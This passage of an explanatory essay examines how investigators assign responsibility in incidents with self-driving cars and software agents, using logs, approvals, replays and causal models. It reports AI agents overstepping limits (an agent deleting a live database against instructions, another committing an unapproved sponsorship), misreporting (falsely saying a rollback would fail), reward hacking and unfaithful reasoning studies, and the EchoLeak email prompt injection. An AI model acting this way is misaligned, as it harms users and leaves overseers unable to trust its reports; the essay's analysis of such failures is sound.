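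Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, announced on X that the driver had floored the accelerator (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The NTSB released nothing until about three weeks after his post. The preliminary evidence supports his claim about the pedal, but when he posted, the public had only his word for what the data contained, and Tesla had an obvious interest in the answer. The victim's family has sued both Tesla and the driver, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026).

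The NTSB's July release left the probable cause of the crash open and described all aspects of it as still under investigation. The Next Web's summary wrongly claimed that the board had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. The data so far supports only the narrower conclusion that the driver's foot, not the software, was commanding the acceleration.

### What an agent's records prove

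A software agent has no pedals, but it usually leaves several kinds of record, each of which answers a different question.

| Record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: the instructions given to the agent | What someone asked for, and any limits they set | What they meant by it |
| Tool call: the agent's command to another program | Which action the agent attempted, and with what details | Whether the action succeeded |
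| Credential: a password or digital key | Whose authority the agent used | Who decided to give it that access |
| Permission settings | What the agent could do without asking | Whether anyone chose the setting or just left the default |
| Approval click | That someone using a particular account accepted a request | Whether that person understood it |

The investigator needs the developer's and deployer's prompts as well as the user's, because an agent often works under standing instructions that the user never sees. The investigator also needs the permission settings that were in force at the time. If the deployer has tightened them since, the current settings will make it look more careful than it was.

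Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes using the log to answer four questions: whether a person set a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful action, whether the action fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something high-risk, such as spending a large sum, without confirmation. Yao applies these questions to the specific step that caused the harm, because an agent may act within its authority at one point and outside it a few hours later.

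Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected to the event and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Every step served the goal he had set, and he had asked for the messages, but he had never approved the sponsorship. The timeline should mark when the agent went from sending messages to committing his money, and list which settings, if any, could have stopped it there.

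Switching off confirmations so that the agent can run by itself is also a handover of control, even if the user did it weeks before the harm. Yao argues that an informed decision to do this can increase the user's share of fault, but doesn't authorize everything the agent does. Someone who agreed to "send replies automatically", for example, has not obviously agreed to let the agent sign contracts. The log should therefore preserve the warning the user saw.

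### What an approval click proves

An approval click is limited evidence of who approved an action and what they understood. The log in the café case shows that someone using the manager's account had the request open for four seconds before accepting it. It doesn't prove that the manager was at the keyboard or noticed that the quantity was in packs. It may not prove what the manager agreed to, unless the system saved the screen as it appeared and the agent then did exactly what the screen described.

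Cars have the same problem. In the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had further data, every driver had hands on the wheel, and nine received no attention warning until the last minute. Autopilot checked for attention by detecting hands on the wheel, so the drivers met its requirement, but they still didn't react to what was in front of them. A hand on the wheel or a click on a button shows that someone did what the system required, which may have been very little.

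The investigator can also check how long the manager usually spent on a request, how many requests arrived that day, and whether the manager had ever refused one. Another test is to show the same screen to other managers without telling them what is wrong. If most of them approve the request, the screen is probably a poor safeguard.

### The agent's own account

An agent can answer at once and in plain English when asked what happened, but its account can be wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses called SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked what had happened, the agent said it had "panicked"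 after seeing empty results, according to the exchange he posted on X. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

Anyone could test the claim about the rollback in minutes, and it was false. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have lost the data for good, so the false claim belongs on the timeline as a separate event. The claim about panic is untestable. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the underlying model writes a new answer based on the conversation, and "panicked" is a plausible answer after a disaster. The database's record of the delete command is much better evidence than either claim.

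Many models also produce reasoning text before they act. This text is more useful than a later explanation because it may influence the action, but it can omit what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

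The evaluator METR repeated the hint test later in 2025 with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them. The reasoning text almost always revealed these hints. An investigator can therefore expect an agent's reasoning text to show signs of a long, difficult plan, but it may not show that a stray phrase nudged the agent towards a bad choice.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest how to rank the evidence. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave models writing rules, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 61.9 percent of its final answers but in only 2.7 percent of its reasoning. So reasoning text seems much harder for a model to tailor than a final report, at least when it is instructed to do so. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, William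 Walden found that models denied relying on hints that had changed their answers, even when he asked them directly.

This evidence suggests that the presence of a detail in the reasoning text is more informative than its absence. If the café agent wrote "packs of ten, so 1,000 cartridges" before ordering, it clearly took the pack size into account. If it wrote nothing about packs, the investigator can't rule out that pack size affected the order. Some products keep only a summary of the reasoning, which is weaker evidence than the full text.

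### Missing or altered records

Some timelines will have gaps that nobody can fill. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation and set aside 131 as indeterminate. For some others, it had no video or logs, and it gave its assessment a confidence level based on the material Tesla reported having. Recording this uncertainty is better than assigning every case to "system" or "driver".

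An experiment can sometimes substitute for a lost record. In 2021, a Tesla crashed near Spring, Texas, and a fire destroyed its onboard storage. The NTSB (2021) tested an identical car on the same road and found that the cruise control would engage but the automatic steering would not. Autopilot requires both, so the test was evidence that Autopilot had not been driving.

Altered records are hard to spot. A hash reveals only edits made after someone calculated it. Records that the suspect party doesn't control are a better check. An agent may have had permission to edit or delete its log, so the investigator should find out before relying on the log.

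Often one party holds nearly all the evidence. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that without a human driver, the automated system could have the only record of a collision, and its maker may control that record. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides fought over crash data that Tesla said it could not find and that the plaintiffs' expert recovered.

How a gap in the records arose affects what an investigator may infer from it. If a recorder overwrote old entries on its normal schedule before anyone knew of the harm, the gap suggests very little. If a company deleted logs after receiving a complaint, or handed over only the extracts that helped it, suspicion is reasonable. Even then, under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an American federal judge may let jurors presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that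 lost it only if that party meant to keep it from the other side. If the party was only careless, the judge can order lesser measures to undo the disadvantage to the other side.

Yao would go further and treat missing or self-serving logs as evidence of a defective design. Courts could also draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or make that party disprove the claim. This would stop companies from improving their position by recording less. It would be unfair to apply these rules to a deployer that had no say in what the product recorded, so it matters that Yao directs the inference at whoever controlled the logging.

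An inference from a missing record should concern only what that record would have shown. If the software firm controlled the approval system and cannot explain why it deleted the saved screen, the investigator might reasonably assume that the screen was less clear than the firm claims, but not that the manager read it.

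## Tracing the causes of the incident

The café timeline shows that the manager approved the order before the agent placed it, but not whether the manager's refusal would have changed anything. To find out, the investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Different ways of making this comparison can give different answers for the same incident.

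### The "but for" test

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act or omission. The investigator should imagine the person acting carefully rather than imagine the person absent. Removing the clerk would show only that there would have been no order. A clerk who typed "ten packs of ten" would probably have received 100 cartridges, so the actual wording counts as a cause under this test. The agent's reading of the request and the manager's approval also count.

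Experiments can sometimes show how a decision affected the outcome. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash did this for Uber's decision to switch off the car's own emergency braking.

The test does not work when two failures are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the café company sends every large request to two managers but needs approval from only one, and both approve the cartridges without reading the request. If either had refused, the other's approval would still have released the order. Neither approval passes the test, so neither manager seems to have caused the loss.

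Courts generally reject that result. If two careless people start separate fires that merge and destroy a house, and either fire would have destroyed it alone, American courts usually treat both as causes. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed asking whether a factor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Each manager's approval passes this test because the agent's misreading plus that one approval was enough to produce the harm, and the misreading alone was not.

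When several safeguards fail together, the "but for" test can't narrow down who is at fault. Suppose the agent should have asked a question, the manager should have read the screen, and the purchasing system should have blocked any order ten times the usual size, but someone had switched the block off. Any one of these safeguards would have stopped the order, so all three failures count as causes. The software firm, the manager and whoever switched off the block can each truthfully say that the others could have prevented the loss, and the test offers no way to rank them.

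Safeguards can also depend on each other. If the purchasing system only sends a warning to a manager who isn't reading messages that week, repairing the warning would not have changed the outcome, so its failure is not a but-for cause. An investigator who treats the safeguards as independent will overestimate how much the warning mattered.

### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of how close a factor came to being decisive. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. A factor that was not a cause has a degree of zero.

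They illustrate it with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching. No other vote would have to change, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch, bringing the vote to 6–5, before one supporter's switch could reverse the result. So k is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

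In the case of the two managers, each approval would make a difference only if the other manager refused. That is one other change, so each approval has a degree of 1/2. This is more sensible than the result of the "but for" test, under which neither approval is a cause. In the original case with one manager, the wording, the misreading and the approval each have a degree of 1. An assessor can't read the degrees as percentages because they don't have to add up to 1 (the six voters' degrees add up to 6).

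The measure also depends on details that have little to do with carelessness. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her degree is 1/2, but Billy's is 0 because his rock never touched the bottle. Likewise, if the purchasing system releases an order at the first approval, the slower of the two managers has a degree of 0, even though both behaved equally badly.

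Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected to have, given what they knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

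This version is closer to how people think about carelessness, but the result depends heavily on whose knowledge the assessor uses. If managers know from experience that one request in 200 contains an expensive mistake, the degree of blame for approving a request unread is only about 1/200. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that legal arguments may depend on what someone should have known. A manager who had read the screen would have seen 1,000 units and a price of $40,000, and the degree of blame for approving the request with that knowledge is close to 1.

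The assessor must also decide which factors to include in the causal model and which rules connect them. Halpern notes that a model with no variable for smoking can never show that smoking caused a cancer. Similarly, a model of the café case that omits the number of requests sent to the manager can't show that the workload contributed, so the company's lawyer may well prefer it. Halpern regards this dependence on the choice of model as an advantage, because it makes people argue openly about which model describes the world better.

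According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, both of which are needed to assign fault.

### Shapley values

An assessor who wants shares that add up to 100 percent can use the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing what a group earns together. The assessor adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and notes which addition first produces the loss. A factor's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it produces the loss.

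The agent's misreading, the first manager's approval and the second manager's approval can occur in six orders. For each order, the table shows which factor is the last one needed to cause the loss, both when the company requires two approvals and when one is enough.

| Order in which the factors are added | Both approvals required | One approval is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, first manager, second manager | Second manager | First manager |
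| Agent, second manager, first manager | First manager | Second manager |
| First manager, agent, second manager | Second manager | Agent |
| First manager, second manager, agent | Agent | Agent |
| Second manager, agent, first manager | First manager | Agent |
| Second manager, first manager, agent | Agent | Agent |

If the company requires both approvals, each factor completes the loss in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the $36,000, or $12,000. If one approval is enough, the misreading completes the loss in four orders and gets two thirds, or $24,000, while each approval completes it in one order and gets a sixth, or $6,000. The managers' shares are halved in the second case because the company's rule is different, even though the managers did the same thing in both.

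Equal shares don't mean equal fault either. Suppose both approvals are required. The first manager phones the supplier to check the quantity and is wrongly told that the order is for 100 cartridges. The second manager clicks "approve" without looking. Each approval gets a one-third share, although only the second manager was obviously careless. The misreading gets the remaining third, but this can't be treated as anyone's fault until someone shows that the software firm should have prevented it.

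The shares also depend on how finely the assessor divides the incident into factors. If the assessor adds the clerk's wording as a fourth necessary factor, every share drops from a third to a quarter. If the assessor splits the software firm's conduct into "didn't ask a question" and "didn't check the quantity", and both were necessary, the firm gets two shares instead of one. Shapley values are good for checking for double counting, but an assessor shouldn't present them as percentages of fault, because the law also weighs how blameworthy each party was.

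### Looking behind the last error

The formulas divide responsibility only among the factors someone has listed, and people tend to list the last mistake before the harm. Accident investigators use structured methods to make themselves look for earlier causes.

One of these is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation. The lowest of its four levels is the unsafe act, which in the Tempe crash was Vasquez looking at a phone instead of the road. The second is the preconditions for that act, such as the dozens of uneventful trips she had already made on the same route. The third is unsafe supervision, such as Uber's failure to review the footage of its operators. The highest is organisational influences, including the decision to cut each crew from two people to one. An investigator who works through all four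 levels is less likely to treat Vasquez as the only cause.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Instead of starting with errors, the investigator draws a diagram of who was supposed to control what, and what information came back to them. For each person or organisation, the investigator then asks what they were responsible for, what they believed was happening, and why their actions made sense to them at the time.

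In the café case, the manager was supposed to control the agent's spending but received only a stream of requests, nearly all of them routine, so it isn't surprising that the manager assumed this one was routine too. The company was supposed to control the quality of approvals but had no information about them, because nobody measured how long managers spent on each request. The software firm may never have learned that customers were approving orders without reading them. CAST draws attention to this missing information, which a chain of events from clerk to agent to manager would leave out.

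Both methods carry a risk because an investigator who looks for an organisational cause can nearly always find one. The further that cause lies from the incident, the harder it is to show that changing it would have helped. Uber's missing second operator is a strong example of an organisational cause because that person would have been in the car. A vague finding such as "poor culture" needs more support.

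### Factors specific to AI agents

HFACS was designed for people, and an AI agent can fail in ways that a pilot can't. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this kind of analysis for agents. They propose three classes of factor:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback it received, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools.
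- Contextual factors come from the situation. The task may be unclear, the agent may have access to more tools than it needs, or a web page may contain false information or a planted instruction.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues stress that the label describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

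Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from the other two classes of causes. They are also the easiest to mistake for a full explanation, because "the agent misunderstood" can seem to explain the whole incident.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. The table shows their analysis alongside the café case.

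| Class | EchoLeak | Café case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious input nor caught the harmful output | The software firm built no check for unusually large orders |
| Contextual | An attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read | The request was ambiguous, and the supplier sold cartridges in packs of ten |
| Cognitive | Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway | The agent took "100" to mean packs, or noticed the ambiguity and ordered anyway |

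Both entries in the last row give alternatives, and the public evidence on EchoLeak isn't enough to determine which happened. Ezell and colleagues would need Microsoft's logs and system documentation to find out. A model that can't distinguish an email from its user's instructions needs a different fix from one that can but follows the email anyway, so an investigator who doesn't know which happened can't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

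The framework is better at explaining the agent's actions than those of the people around it. The manager's approval doesn't fit naturally into any of the three classes, so an investigator would still need a method like HFACS or CAST to analyze that part of the incident.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

Many products divide a task among several agents, and different companies may have built them. If one agent looks up the pack size and another places the order, an assessor may need to know which one made the mistake. The logs can be very long, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the source of an error.

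*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first major test, a dataset called Who&When compiled from 184 failed tasks across 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the "decisive" step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a "but for" test that selects the earliest mistake when more than one qualifies. Each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours labelling and was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. The best automated methods named the correct agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the correct step in only 14.2 percent.

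Methods have improved a lot since then. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model map which steps relied on which earlier ones, mark the suspicious steps and trace their effects before choosing the decisive error. With GLM-5.2, the method identified the right agent in 72.3 percent of the Who&When cases and the right step in 52.7 percent. When the same model read the whole log and answered directly, it found the right step in only 17.9 percent of cases.

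They did better on 300 text logs from Who&When Pro, identifying the agent with 85.4 percent accuracy and the step with 80.3 percent. But the failures in that dataset are artificial. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This ensures that the correct answer is known, but it can also leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in two of the dataset's systems, a simple classifier could find 95 to 100 percent of the planted errors by reading the reasoning at each step separately, without checking whether it contradicted anything earlier.

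Xu and Gao also found that models trained on the answers exploited one such clue, the point where the recorded reasoning stops, while general-purpose models mostly didn't. DeFA relies on general-purpose models, so its score may be sound. But a real incident is more like the natural failures in Who&When, where DeFA chose the wrong step almost half the time.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes introducing an error from passing one on, a difference that matters for fault. In one example, code correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The method checks whether each agent used its source faithfully. Across 1,228 failed runs, its step accuracy was the best or joint best of eight methods on every group of cases, but it was only 31.0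 and 54.0 percent on the two parts of Who&When.

Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service tasks to look for an action that had made success impossible. They could confirm one in only 66 tasks (11.1 percent). In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still achievable. The convention is to label such failures at the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. Always naming the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right in 67 to 96 percent of cases.

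These tools can save an investigator time by suggesting where to look, but they aren't accurate enough to settle a dispute between two companies. The "responsible agent" they identify is a piece of software, so someone still has to work out which people could have prevented its mistake.

### Replaying the incident

An investigator can test a suspected cause more directly by restoring the agent to the moment before the mistake, changing one thing and letting it continue. The investigator could give the purchasing agent the clerk's request again, this time with "ten packs of ten", and see what it orders. This needs the same model version and settings, and a simulated supplier so that the agent doesn't order real cartridges.

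One replay proves little, because the same agent can behave differently on the same input. A model's output is usually partly random. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that even with the randomness set to zero, the output of a model running on a provider's shared computers can vary, because small rounding differences arise depending on how many requests the computers process together.

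Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how misleading a single replay can be. They collected 62 failures by agents doing simulated back-office work for an online shop, choosing tasks that the agents failed repeatedly. When they restarted the runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7 percent of the replays succeeded. An investigator who made a useless change and replayed the run once would have had roughly that chance of wrongly concluding that the change worked.

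Their remedy was to add a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. They replayed the run five times with each proposed correction and five times with the agent's original action, starting from the same step, and counted only the difference in success. In one case, most of the AI models they asked for a diagnosis proposed correcting an email near the end of the run. All five replays succeeded with that correction, compared with one in five with the original email. Another model proposed changing a refund one step earlier. None of the five replays with that change succeeded, compared with three in five with the original refund, so the change made things worse.

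Grok 4.7 had the largest average gain of the 13 models tested, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

A run of identical results can also mislead. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) replayed agents' decisions at least three times each, and often every replay failed. Three failures in a row are not conclusive, because an agent that succeeds 63 percent of the time will fail all three replays about one time in 20.

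In the café case, the investigator might run each version of the request 20 times. Suppose the agent orders too many cartridges in 12 runs with the clerk's wording and in one run with the clearer wording. The clearer wording would then have prevented about 11 of every 12 mistakes, so it would probably have prevented this one. The runs show what the agent tends to do, not what caused this particular mistake, but a civil court usually needs to know only what is more likely than not. The same figures would also be evidence against the software firm, which should have been able to catch in testing an agent that gets an ordinary sentence wrong more than half the time.

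Replays are harder to interpret when the agent took many steps. Shah points out that re-running an early, irrelevant step also re-runs everything after it, including the step that mattered, so the early step can appear to have caused the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a step has almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large indirect one, because it changed what the agent chose to do at a later step.

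Shah chooses the latest step at which deciding again could still have rescued the run, while Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake. The two rules can identify different steps in the same log, and therefore different companies if each built one of the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise separates the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have saved it. An assessor who names a step should therefore state the criterion used to choose it.

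Two steps may also cause a failure only in combination. Testing them one at a time can then make each look fully responsible, for a total of about 200 percent. Shah uses Shapley values to correct this. In an artificial example with two equally necessary steps and one irrelevant one, the method gave 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the right answer. He validated it only on artificial examples, where he already knew the causes.

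Replays are also done with hindsight. Canale and Soulis had four models diagnose the failures afterwards and also watch the same runs live, with one chance to step in. Three did about equally well at both. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it knew the run had failed, but by 30.6 points when it had to decide live. A replay might show that refusing the cartridge order would have saved $36,000, but not how obvious this was to a manager who didn't know the order was wrong.

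### From causes to culpability

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a way to connect causal analysis to legal fault. Their Operational Agency Graph is a diagram of how the people, organisations and AI systems involved influenced one another. It is meant to trace culpability through the AI systems, which hold no share of fault themselves, to the humans behind them.

One proposed method treats three features of the AI system as indirect evidence about people. The goals it pursued are evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences is evidence of foresight, and its safety features are evidence of the standard of care. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying and no human chose it, so an assessor looking for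 a guilty person in the usual way would find nobody. With a graph of the causes, the assessor can trace the copying back to whoever set the agent's goals and whoever left out a restriction on copying.

In the café case, the first feature reveals little, because the agent was trying to buy cartridges and nobody meant to order too many. The second is more useful, because if the log shows that the agent had calculated 1,000 cartridges and had access to past orders of 100, the agent had the information to detect the mistake. The third leads to the software firm, which decided whether the agent would compare the two figures or ask the clerk a question.

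The graph leaves the hardest decisions to the assessor, who has to choose which parties to include and whether a link reflects a real influence or just a business relationship. The three features are also only stand-ins for human fault. An agent's ability to predict a bad outcome doesn't prove that its developer foresaw it, and a missing safety feature is evidence of carelessness only if a reasonable developer would have included it. The graph can show that the manager's approval came between the agent's mistake and the loss, but it can't show whether a reasonable person with thirty requests that week would have read this one, because that depends on the manager's job.

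## Judging the person who was supervising

Refusing the cartridge order would have saved the café company $36,000, but that alone doesn't put the manager at fault. Negligence law compares people with a reasonable person in the same position, so the assessor has to find out what the position was really like. Four questions cover most of it:

- Did the supervisor know of the danger, or have enough information that they should have known?
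- Was there time to act?
- Did the supervisor have the authority to stop the system, and a working way to do it?
- Did the workload leave room for paying attention?

The answers mostly count against the café manager. The screen showed 1,000 units and a total of $40,000. The request had been waiting for more than ten minutes, and nothing forced the manager to answer within four seconds. The manager could refuse with a click, and thirty requests a week is only about six a day. But small changes to the facts would reverse this. A manager who is covering for two absent colleagues may have no time to read. A manager whose boss complains about every delayed order can click "refuse" but has little authority to do so. If the screen had shown only "100 filter cartridges", the manager would have had no warning.

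Being unable to respond excuses a supervisor only if they didn't cause that inability, so the assessor should also apply the questions to the period before the last moment. A driver who looks up half a second before a collision has no time to act, but may have spent the previous minute choosing not to look.

### Watching an automated car

People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) summarises research showing that drivers who have supervised for a long time are less aware of what is happening around them and need time to catch up before they can respond well. Some pick up a phone, and others keep facing the road while their minds wander, often without noticing. Even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

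Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin illustrates it with the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, but the pilots went several minutes without checking the engine readings. When the autopilot switched off, they were paying too little attention to pull out of the dive.

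Supervisors also need more time to take over than many people expect. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when there was no emergency or deadline, and were slower on average if they had been reading. People respond faster to an urgent warning, but they may still respond badly. In the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA examined, the drivers got control back less than a second before impact on average. Nobody could fairly fault them for what they did in that second, so any fault has to come from the seconds before it, when the hazard was already in view.

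Crash reports are consistent with this research, but they can't confirm it. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7 percent of the crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8 percent of the others. But reporters may look harder for phone use when the car was partly driving itself, and drivers who like using their phones may be more likely to turn on the automation.

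Inattention is therefore predictable, which matters a good deal when judging a company that relies on a person's attention. That predictability doesn't excuse every inattentive driver, because some distractions, such as opening a news app, are a choice in a way that a wandering mind is not.

### Approving a software agent's actions

Supervising a software agent often means answering requests for permission to run a command, read a file or connect to a website. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers about seven kinds of request and found that 64 percent often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet and connected tools.

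Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about an incident probably doesn't make anyone careless, and the survey can't show what caused the gap. But an employer who points to a training course on AI risks has shown only that the supervisor knew of the danger, not that careful approval was realistic.

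Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Only 47.7 percent believed they read requests carefully, and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

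Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative. There is less evidence of actual behaviour. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure isn't clear evidence of rubber-stamping. They also describe an experiment by a researcher named Yan that avoids this problem, because some of the agent's actions clearly went too far. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Participants who could set standing rules in advance mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until they were likely to click "approve".

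When an agent loses files, judging the supervisor depends partly on how the approval failed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so a user could read the whole request and still miss the danger. Switching off the prompts, however, is a choice, and an assessor can ask whether it was reasonable.

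### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a supervisor who takes the blame after an accident involving a system they barely controlled. The term compares the supervisor to the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, except that the supervisor protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident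 Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators did make a serious error, but the instrument readings they relied on had made that error more likely.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, is a harder case. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and much of the aircraft's computer control shut off. One pilot pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But the stall warning stopped whenever the plane's angle became too extreme for the computer to treat as valid, and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action set off the alarm. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying without the usual protections.

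People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. People blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

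Office workers can end up in a similar position. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises interviews with 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Some systems approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the decisions. One worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The article also questions a recent MIT Sloan Management Review recommendation that companies name a human accountable for every decision. Customers then have someone to complain to, but that person gains no control over the decision.

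Elish's cases show how a moral crumple zone can form, but not how often. She was also writing about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so a court may well assign blame more fairly than news coverage does.

### Telling careless supervisors from scapegoats

Some supervisors are plainly careless, such as George McGee, the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, who was reaching for a dropped phone. Someone who agrees to watch a dangerous machine has made a commitment that other people's safety depends on. If assessors blamed the system for every lapse, supervisors would also have less reason to pay attention. Htin goes too far in blaming the system by presenting the Tempe operator's television show as an example of the vigilance decrement, even though the show had been streaming throughout the trip.

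A fair test is to ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen, training and workload could have prevented the harm by paying attention, and whether most people in the job could have kept up that level of attention for a whole shift.

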